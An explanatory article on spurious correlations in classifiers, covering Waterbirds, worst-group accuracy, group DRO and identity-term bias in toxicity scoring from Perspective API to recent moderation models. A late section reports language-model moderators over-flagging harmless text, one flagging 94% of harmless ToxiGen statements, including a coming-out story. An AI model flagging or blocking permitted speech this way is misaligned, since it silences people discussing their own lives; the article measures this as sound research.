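# Debugging classifiers with known spurious correlations: Waterbirds and toxic-comment bias

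## Shortcuts, groups and what a known spurious correlation is good for

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but is not part of what the label means. Two examples have become standard test cases. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so the background predicts the kind of bird. In collections of online comments that people have rated for toxicity, words that name demographic groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim", appear more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones, so these words, called identity terms, predict the rating. The core feature is what the label is meant to track, which is the bird itself in Waterbirds and the abuse in the comments.

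A classifier can learn the core feature, the spurious pattern, or a mixture of the two. A spurious correlation becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it to make predictions. Research communities have different names for much the same problem. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) list among these names "shortcut learning", "simplicity bias" and the "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals). They observe that researchers mostly cite work that uses their own community's name for the problem.

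### Why a low average loss does not identify the cue

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters θ, which in a modern network can run to millions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels. A loss function ℓ scores how bad each output is. The ordinary procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

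Here x is an image or a comment and y is its label. The formula has no term for birds, water or abuse. If one setting of the parameters relies on the bird, another relies on the scenery, and both reach the same average loss, then the two are equally good under ERM.

The usual test, on examples the model has not seen, fails to expose a shortcut because those examples normally come from the same source and contain the same pattern. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules also fit new images with the same layout,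 so accuracy on them doesn't reveal which rule the network learned. When the layout changed, the network dropped to random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

The same thing happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others.

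### Deep features and the decision layer

To see where a cue could enter a prediction, it helps to cut the network in two, as Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, do. Everything before the final layer turns the input into a list of numbers, the deep features h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on. ResNet-50, a common image network, produces 2,048 of them. The final layer, or decision layer, multiplies each deep feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class k:

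$$s_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j w_{kj}\, h_j(x)$$

The model predicts the class with the highest score. The first part of the network remains opaque, but the second is plain arithmetic. If one deep feature responds to water, its weight in the waterbird score shows how much water contributes to that score, at least if no other deep feature carries the same information. Nobody can check thousands of weights per class by eye, so Wong and colleagues replace the decision layer with a sparse one, in which nearly all weights are exactly zero and a person can inspect the rest. They wanted debugging tools that help a designer uncover unexpected behaviour, and did not try to explain everything the model does.

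### Groups and worst-group accuracy

An average can hide a failure on rare examples, so the standard measurement splits the data up first. A group is the set of examples that share one label y and one value a of the spurious cue. Waterbirds has four: each kind of bird on each kind of background. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups, where the cue points to the wrong label and training examples are scarce. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy of a classifier f on whichever group it handles worst:

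$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{(y,a)} \Pr\left[f(x) = y \mid \text{label } y,\ \text{cue } a\right]$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a model could get all 56 wrong and lose little more than one percentage point of average training accuracy. The paper's ERM-trained network had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst group.

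That network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so even splitting the *training* accuracy by group would not have revealed the problem. A large network can apparently memorise a few exceptions and rely on the background for the other images. Worst-group accuracy on new images reveals the failure, but it is still indirect evidence of a shortcut, because a group with 56 training examples might be hard for other reasons too.

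### Why the easy cue tends to win

ERM does not distinguish between cues that give the same loss, but in practice networks are more likely to learn some of them than others. Geirhos and colleagues compared this tendency to learn easy cues to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, the observation that speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". They argued that what counts as easy depends on the architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, tends to make a network stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual optimisation method also favours simple functions. The network that sorted stars and moons by position could do so because its first layer connected every pixel to every unit. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken that shortcut.

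In 2020 this was a summary of observed tendencies, but *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of it for a small network. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The core feature is whether the first two entries differ, which determines the label, though neither entry alone carries any information about it. The third entry is the spurious cue, and it matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples.

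At first the weights on both features grow exponentially, but the cue starts far ahead, and its lead is larger for longer inputs. The cue then slows the learning of the core feature. Once the cue fits the majority examples, their loss is low and they hardly change the weights, while the minority examples still have a high loss but are too few to compensate. If λ shrinks faster than one over the logarithm of the input length, accuracy on the majority tends to 100% and accuracy on the minority to zero, even with roughly as much data as would suffice to learn the core feature if the cue were absent.

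The network does better when the minority is a fixed share of the data, though for this case LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and an idealised calculation for a single neuron, not a full proof. The weight on the spurious feature overshoots and then shrinks back, some neurons learn the core feature, and with a large enough minority the network eventually classifies both groups correctly. The network still retains the spurious feature, and its neurons divide into two separate sets, one for each feature. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the same order of learning, spurious feature first, from a different simplified model.

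Another account, from Truong and Truong (2026) in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, is that escape from a shortcut depends on weight decay, a training term that pulls the weights towards zero. With too little decay the network keeps using the shortcut, with a moderate amount it stops using it after a delay, and with too much it learns very little. The support for this account is weak. The theory requires shortcut solutions to have larger weights than the alternatives, but it assumes they have smaller weights in part of its argument for why training reaches the shortcut first. On Waterbirds the predicted switch did not happen, and worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7% and 9% at every setting.

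One of their experiments is useful whether or not their theory holds. They gave each of ten classes of small photographs its own border colour and varied how often the colour matched the class. When it matched half the time, the network later classified 78.2% of borderless images correctly. Accuracy fell to 58.5% when the border matched 95% of the time, and to 10.2%, about what guessing would give, when it always matched. Even a small share of training images with mismatched borders made the network much more accurate on borderless images.

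### A known cue as an answer key

Suppose a user asks why a model classified a picture as a waterbird, and a tool returns a heatmap that highlights the water. The heatmap is a post hoc explanation, which means it is computed after the model has been trained. The model may rely on the water, or the tool may be misleading. With an ordinary model and dataset, the user can't tell which, because nobody has the right answer to compare the heatmap with.

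When researchers know about a spurious correlation, they can build test examples in which the cue appears without its usual label, to find out whether the model uses it. They can then check whether the explanation agrees. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes creating datasets with and without an induced correlation, verifying automatically which models have picked it up, and then scoring each explanation method by how well its attention to the spurious object matches the truth. People then try to pick out the offending models from the explanations alone. The models have to be checked first because a heatmap that leaves the background dark is correct only if the model ignores the background.

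Testing explanations with users also matters, because a tool may highlight the right region without helping them recognize the problem. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest, then compared heatmaps with masks that marked these backgrounds. They also showed explanations to users, who did not convincingly reject the model with the planted shortcut, though they did reject models with other faults.

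*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) first uses a score to confirm that the model relies on the planted signal, then defines the ideal explanation as one that gives relevance only to that signal. This standard suits a model that uses only the shortcut, but many models use both the shortcut and the real features. *Hide and Seek* (2026) allows for this by putting a coloured block, one colour per class, into 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the training images, and training a separate classifier at each rate. The gap between a classifier's accuracy with and without the blocks measures how far it depends on them, and a good explanation method should give scores that follow this gap.

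A known spurious correlation tests whether a debugging tool can reveal one particular shortcut, which the testers already had in mind and which may be as conspicuous as a coloured block. A tool that passes might still miss a subtler shortcut. Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to trust a tool to find unknown shortcuts if it cannot reveal one that everyone knows is there.

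### Correlated, encoded, relied upon

People often confuse three properties of a cue: whether it is correlated with the label in the data, whether the model encodes it (the cue can be decoded from the model's internal activations), and whether the model relies on it (changing the cue changes the output). Neither of the first two implies the third.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows that a classifier can ignore a pattern that is strongly correlated with a label in the data. The study used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava selected ten surface patterns that were correlated with a label, had a language model edit each pattern out of real examples while preserving the meaning, and measured how much the classifier's prediction changed. BERT, a widely used language model, relied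 on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later relative, relied on six. Neither model used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten. Such edits inevitably change other things in the sentence too, but according to Ravuru and Srivastava, this would tend to overstate a pattern's effect, which makes the null results more believable.

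A model can encode a cue without relying on it. The usual test for encoding is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the cue from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but finding out whether the model uses it requires an intervention. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) removes the encoding of a property and checks whether the model gets worse at a task that requires it.

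Let v be the direction in which the deep features move when the background changes from land to water, and let w be the decision layer's weights for the waterbird score. A step of size t along v changes the score by t(w·v). If w·v is zero, the background has no effect on the score, no matter how clearly the deep features encode it.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird always agree in training, so a model can fit the labels using either one. With ordinary training, DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. They then estimated the direction v from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and added a loss penalty for making the score sensitive to movement along it. This raised worst-group accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%,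 depending on the form of the penalty. With three of the penalties, a background detector fixed before training still worked almost perfectly afterwards, even though the network had largely stopped relying on the background. Detecting the background inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it as a shortcut. With the penalties that gave the highest accuracy, the detector fell towards chance, apparently because the network had stopped encoding the background at all.

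Waterbirds and toxic-comment classification, the two standard cases, differ in where the spurious cue came from. Researchers created the Waterbirds cue by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so they know exactly which pixels belong to it and can swap them without changing the bird. They found the identity-term cue in comments that real people had written. A word like "Muslim" may be incidental to the abuse or may name its target, so researchers can't remove it as cleanly.

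## Identity terms in toxic-comment data, from 2018

In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched a free service called Perspective API. It scores the toxicity of a piece of text from 0 to 1, and publishers such as the New York Times used it to help moderate their comment sections. Early classifiers of this kind gave high scores to harmless sentences, including "I am a gay man". Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the problem to the training data in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), which they presented at a conference in 2018.

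The data were 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or not, and "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people likely to leave the discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Bayes' rule converts these figures into the one that matters to a classifier, which is how many of the comments containing "gay" are toxic. The calculation also needs the toxic share of all comments, which was 9.6% in the 31,866 comments that the researchers held back for testing:

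$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{toxic})\,P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

So if a model's only information about a comment were that it contained "gay", "toxic" would be the more accurate prediction. The researchers listed 51 identity terms by hand and looked for similar imbalances. The last column below shows the results of applying the same rule to some of their published frequencies. The results are approximate because those frequencies were rounded.

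| Word | Toxic comments with the word | All comments with the word | Implied toxic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

Comment length made the bias worse, because toxic comments tend to be short and the imbalance for identity terms was greatest among short comments. "I am a gay man" has five words, so its length and its vocabulary were both associated with the toxic label. The classifier was a convolutional network that could in principle take context into account, but it had few examples to learn this from. Only about 640 training comments contained "gay", and about 270 of those were harmless, many of them presumably long.

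### Adding harmless examples

Dixon and colleagues changed only the data, not the network. For the terms with the worst imbalances, they added harmless text containing the term until the share of examples with that term that were toxic matched the share in the whole dataset. They did this separately for each range of comment lengths. If length is ignored, this rule requires about 3,200 new passages for "gay" alone, compared with the 4,620 they added in total. Because the original problem was a shortage of harmless comments with these terms, they took passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed that these were not toxic. They had 1,000 of the passages labelled as a check, and 99.5% were harmless.

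Adding data might improve a classifier regardless of what the data contains, so the researchers also trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each version ten times because results vary between training runs.

To test the models, the researchers wrote sentence templates with a blank for the identity term. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever goes in the blank, and "___ people are gross and universally terrible" is toxic. Filling the blanks produced about 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, any difference in score between "gay" and "Canadian" in the same template comes from the model's response to the word. Unlike the word counts above, which measure only correlation, the templates therefore measure how much the model relies on the identity term.

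For each term t, the researchers compared the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless sentences that the model flags, with the rate over all the templates. They then added up the differences:

$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t} \left| \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \right|$$

They did the same for false negatives, the toxic sentences the model misses. They also reported AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. AUC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

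| Measure | Original data | Random passages added | Balancing passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| False positive differences | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False negative differences | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

With about 50 terms, the sum for a single model can't exceed 50, so the last two rows presumably pool all ten training runs. If so, the typical gap between one term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 to 11 percentage points.

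Random Wikipedia text, added as a control, left the gaps slightly larger than before, which is good evidence that the imbalance was a cause of the problem. The templates don't read like an encyclopedia, so at least part of the improvement carried over to other kinds of text and didn't come merely from the network learning to treat encyclopedic prose as harmless. AUC on ordinary comments fell by only 0.001. The repair was far from complete, and false positive rates still varied a good deal between terms.

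### From pinned AUC to three separate measures

A classifier can rank comments well within each group and still treat the groups differently. Suppose it adds 0.3 to the score of every comment containing "gay". Those comments keep the same ranking relative to each other, so their AUC doesn't change. But a harmless comment with the word may now score higher than a toxic comment without it. Dixon and colleagues introduced pinned AUC to detect such shifts. It mixes equal numbers of comments from one identity group and from the full dataset, then computes the AUC of the mixture.

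Largely the same team soon advised against using it on real data. The trouble, as Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed, is that the result depends on how many of the group's comments are toxic. Let D⁺ and D⁻ be the toxic and harmless comments in the general sample, and D⁺ with a subscript g and D⁻ with a subscript g those in the group. Pinned AUC is then a weighted average of four ordinary AUCs:

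$$\begin{aligned}
\text{pAUC}_g = \frac{1}{N}\Big[ & |D^-||D^+|\,\text{AUC}(D^-, D^+) + |D_g^-||D_g^+|\,\text{AUC}(D_g^-, D_g^+) \\
& + |D^-||D_g^+|\,\text{AUC}(D^-, D_g^+) + |D_g^-||D^+|\,\text{AUC}(D_g^-, D^+) \Big]
\end{aligned}$$

Here N is the total number of pairs of one harmless and one toxic comment. False alarms about the group lower the last AUC, which gets less weight when the group has few harmless comments. To show the effect, the researchers deleted half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the templates and retested the first version of Perspective's model. Its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, although the model had not changed. Real comments about frequently attacked groups also include few harmless ones relative to toxic ones, so pinned AUC would tend to understate the bias where it is worst.

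The replacement was to report the parts separately. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compare each identity group with the background, meaning all the comments outside the group:

- Subgroup AUC uses harmless and toxic comments from the group. A low value means that the model can't tell abuse from harmless talk when the identity comes up.
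- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) uses toxic comments from the background and harmless comments from the group. A low value means false alarms about the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) uses harmless comments from the background and toxic comments from the group. A low value means missed abuse of the group.

As a made-up example of BPSN AUC, suppose two toxic comments that don't mention gay people score 0.80 and 0.60, and two harmless comments that do mention them score 0.70 and 0.20. The 0.80 comment outscores both harmless ones, while the 0.60 comment outscores only the one at 0.20. Three of the four pairs of a toxic and a harmless comment are therefore in the right order, so BPSN AUC is 0.75. No cut-off can separate the toxic comments from the harmless ones. At 0.65, for example, a moderator would remove the harmless comment at 0.70 and keep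 the toxic one at 0.60.

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first version of Perspective's model, TOXICITY@1, with the latest at the time, TOXICITY@6, whose training included the kind of balancing data described above. On the templates, BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". A value of 0.43 is worse than chance, and means that TOXICITY@1 usually gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher score than a hateful sentence about some other group. TOXICITY@1 scored all sentences containing "homosexual" too high, but it still distinguished the hateful ones from the harmless ones very well, with a Subgroup AUC of 0.98.

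The repair looks less successful on another measure from the same paper, the negative average equality gap. This compares harmless sentences that contain a term with harmless sentences that do not, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 when every sentence with the term outscores every sentence without it. For "gay" it fell only from 0.48 to 0.47, so even in TOXICITY@6 a harmless sentence containing the word outscored a harmless one without it about 97% of the time. The new model had mostly lowered such sentences below the toxic ones, which is what matters for a moderator with a fixed cut-off, but it still responded strongly to the word.

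Word counts don't fully explain the bias either. "Bisexual" was rarer in toxic Wikipedia comments than in comments overall, but harmless sentences with "bisexual" got higher toxicity scores than other harmless sentences about 85% of the time in TOXICITY@1 and 91% in TOXICITY@6. One possible reason is that neural networks represent related words similarly, so what a model learns about "homosexual" carries over to "bisexual".

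### Real comments and the CivilComments benchmark

Another weakness of templates is that few people write like them. Borkan and colleagues therefore also released about 1.8 million real comments from online forums, all rated for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, crowd workers had also marked which identities the comment referred to. People can recognise references that a word list misses, such as "same-sex marriage" or "people who do not believe in any god".

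Both versions of Perspective showed more bias on these comments than on the templates, with AUCs that were lower and varied more between groups. The variation is the better evidence of bias, because low AUCs alone could just mean that real comments are harder to judge or that their labels are noisier. The groups with the worst results were roughly the same as before. Borkan and colleagues attribute the difference in measured bias to the templates' deliberate simplicity. Simple templates can expose large errors tied to one particular word but tend to miss subtler ones.

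TOXICITY@6 clearly improved on real comments shorter than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of the balancing data, but it changed much less over real comments of all lengths. Even among the short comments, results didn't improve for those about black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no balancing text.

In 2021 WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for testing models on unfamiliar data, turned the comments with identity labels into the test that researchers usually call CivilComments. It combines eight identity categories (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, black and white) with two labels, toxic and non-toxic, to make 16 groups. Like Waterbirds, it uses worst-group accuracy as the score, and researchers have since used it to compare ways of retraining a model's last layer.

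Every Waterbirds image belongs to exactly one of four groups, but the CivilComments groups overlap. A harmless comment about black Christian women belongs to three of them, and a comment that mentions none of the eight identities belongs to none. There is no single cue to remove, and a change that helps one group can hurt another. For example, a model that becomes less likely to flag comments about Muslims will do better on the harmless ones and worse on the toxic ones. Worst-group accuracy is again only indirect evidence that a model relies on identity mentions, because comments about Muslims also differ from other comments in topic and style.

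### Is the correlation spurious?

People attack some groups more than others, so the correlation between identity terms and toxicity is more than an accident of sampling. In the data that Borkan and colleagues released, 28.4% of comments about homosexual people were toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments. They had partly preselected comments that were likely to mention identities, so the true rates may differ. Someone who had to guess whether a comment was toxic without reading it would be right to consider any identity it mentioned.

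Calling the correlation spurious is therefore a claim about what "toxic" means, since naming a group isn't rude, even if rude people often do it. If a model had little else to go on, using the mention of a group would reduce its errors on average. But a model given the whole comment has better evidence, and the balancing experiment suggests that it performs almost as well when it relies less on the identity term. The shortcut's errors also fall disproportionately on people talking about their own lives.

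The harm from this shortcut depends on how the scores are used, which Dixon and colleagues treated separately from bias in the model. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a cut-off, the shortcut makes it hard to discuss gay people there. But if moderators review every comment before it appears, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may be published sooner than others.

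Unlike the background in a Waterbirds image, an identity term can be part of the abuse. "I hate all Muslims" is toxic because it expresses hatred of Muslims, and deleting "Muslims" removes the insult. A good classifier has to detect the term and interpret how it is used. A classifier is using a shortcut only when the mention by itself affects the prediction.

The labels are a more serious problem, because the people who rate comments have biases too. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues studied tweets in African-American English, a dialect that toxicity classifiers flag too often. When they told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters became less likely to call it offensive. Some of the original labels evidently reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect.

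Replacing human raters with language models doesn't easily fix biased labels. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had language models label seven hate-speech datasets and then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in standard American English. Mentioning the dialect in the prompt increased the bias, whereas mentioning it to Sap's human raters had reduced theirs.

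If raters mistake a dialect for rudeness, their labels will partly record dialect. A classifier that repeats the mistake will then be scored as correct on a test set labeled by the same raters, including in its worst-group accuracy. Templates avoid this because the people who write the sentences also decide which ones are toxic, but simple templates leave out dialect and most of the other things that raters get wrong.

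Outsiders can't tell how much of Perspective's bias came from its raters. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw never documented who the raters were, and that its instructions to them differed from its public definition of toxicity. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone.

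### Moderation systems in 2025 and 2026

Commercial services still had the problem described in the first paper in 2024. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August of that year. In one experiment, they used Dixon's templates and real comments to compare sentences that name a minority with copies that name the corresponding majority. Terms for LGBTQ+ people raised the scores in every service. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average increase was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ category. OpenAI's service appeared to be the least biased.

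Perspective did comparatively well on neutral mentions of identity terms. When the researchers read a sample of false positives, they attributed only 6% of Perspective's to such mentions, compared with 15% to 27% for the other four services. This may be a lasting benefit of Jigsaw's repairs, but Perspective was also very lenient in general. On ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written statements about minority groups, it wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements and missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, many of which contain no slur or insult.

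Platforms are now turning to language models, which read a written policy and decide whether a comment violates it. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six open models on about 200 statements from ToxiGen, half of them harmless, and found that error rates varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94% of the harmless statements and missed 1% of the toxic ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 1% and missed 72%. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, was much better balanced, flagging 19% and missing 5%. Llama and Mistral-7B both flagged a harmless statement about how freeing it had been to come out to one's parents.

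Llama's 94% should not be read as a measure of identity-term bias, because the same model flagged 85% of harmless content across all seven of Hu's benchmarks, including several that have nothing to do with identity. Its answers also depended on the question's format. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", its false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 97% to 33%. Separating the effect of an identity term from general over-caution requires matched sentences like Dixon's, and Hu's benchmark has none.

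Larger models seem to flag fewer harmless comments as toxic. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, which tested eleven language models on harmless comments from the Civil Comments data. Offensive words do not explain all the remaining errors, since about half of GPT-4o's false positives contained none. In a closer comparison, GPT-4 Turbo produced fewer false positives than the weaker models, but its errors were more strongly linked to particular topics, such as politics and conspiracy theories. Adding a short phrase about a topic before a comment changed how often the models flagged it. So a model may respond less to individual words and still have shortcuts, which are harder to find because nobody can list them in advance.

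Different systems can also classify the same sentence differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on content about 125 groups and found systematic differences in where they set the threshold for hate speech. One test put a slur into a positive sentence of the form "All ___ are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, while others seemed to rely on the overall sentiment.

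Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are harder still. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts that people from the affected communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Agreement was lowest for the slur against black people, on which nearly every system did worse than chance. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers designed it for requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

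These scores are low partly because the annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, information a moderation model usually lacks. Better instructions helped only to a degree. When Chance and Chang instructed Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Most of that gain came from a general drop in the scores it gave posts. These fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model became more likely to miss real abuse.

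Most of the models in these studies date from 2024, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do on the same tests.

Perspective's last day will be December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool. The closure affects a lot of research. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 29 that used it to filter the training data of language models. Such filters remove harmless text about gay people or in African-American English along with the abuse, so one classifier's bias can affect the language models trained on the filtered data. Open alternatives often depend on Jigsaw's data too. For example, Toxic-BERT and Debiased-BERT, two public classifiers that researchers later examined with sparse decision layers, were trained on comments that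 Jigsaw released.

Older results were already difficult to reproduce, because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users request a particular version. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can check old findings against a fixed set of scores. But a test like Dixon's requires changing one word in a sentence and scoring it again, and after December nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to do that with a new sentence.

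## Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy, from 2019

Sagawa and colleagues chose the background of every Waterbirds image, so unlike the Jigsaw researchers, they could set how often the background matched the label.

### Construction and group counts

The birds come from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with a mask marking each bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues called a species a waterbird if it was a seabird, such as an albatross, gull or tern, or a waterfowl, such as a mallard or grebe. All other species became landbirds. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a background from Places, a large collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds have the matching background.

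| Group | Training images | Accuracy if a classifier uses only the background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |

The original paper gives only the total, 4,795, and the size of the smallest group, 56 waterbirds on land. Some papers assign the other counts to the wrong birds, but the 95% rule lets us check them. If 56 is 5% of the waterbirds, there must be about 1,120 waterbirds, which is close to 56 plus 1,057, or 1,113. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, assign the counts to the same groups as the table above. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) swaps the two kinds of bird, giving 3,682 waterbirds and 1,113 landbirds.

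Sagawa and colleagues kept CUB's test set and moved a random fifth of its training images into a validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. In both sets, half the birds of each kind are shown on land and half on water.

### A classifier that uses only the background

Suppose a classifier uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" whenever it detects water and "landbird" otherwise. It classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. Its accuracy on the test set is 50%, because half of each kind of bird is on the wrong background, and its accuracy on both minority groups is 0%.

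The average test accuracy in the original paper would not reveal this failure. Sagawa and colleagues computed it by weighting the four groups by their sizes in the training set, so the background-only classifier would again score 95%. Their ordinary network scored 97.3%, only 2.3 points higher. But it classified 60% of its worst group correctly, so it must have used the birds to some extent.

A worst-group accuracy of 0% doesn't prove that a model uses the background. A classifier that labels every image "landbird" also scores 0% on waterbirds on land, and it gets 77% of the training images right. Distinguishing it from a classifier that uses the background requires looking at all four groups, since the one that always predicts "landbird" is always right about landbirds on water and always wrong about waterbirds on water.

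A land background also predicts the type of bird more reliably than a water background does. Landbirds make up 98% of the training images with a land background, but waterbirds make up only 85% of those with a water background, because there are many more landbirds overall. A network may learn this difference, which would help explain why waterbirds on land are the harder of the two minority groups.

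### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Sagawa and colleagues tried to prevent the shortcut by changing what training minimises. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss on the worst group, where n_g is the number of training images in group g:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

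Suppose, for example, that the average losses are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.5 for landbirds on water, 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.2 for waterbirds on water. ERM minimises the average over all images, which is only 0.16. Group DRO minimises the largest group loss, 2.0, which can fall only if the network gets better at waterbirds on land.

Always training on whichever group is currently the worst tends to be unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and changes the weights gradually. At each step it picks a group at random, with equal chances, and then an example from that group. It raises the group's weight according to the loss on that example, rescales all the weights so that they add up to one, and then adjusts the network by an amount proportional to the group's weight:

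$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q\, \ell(\theta; (x,y))}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

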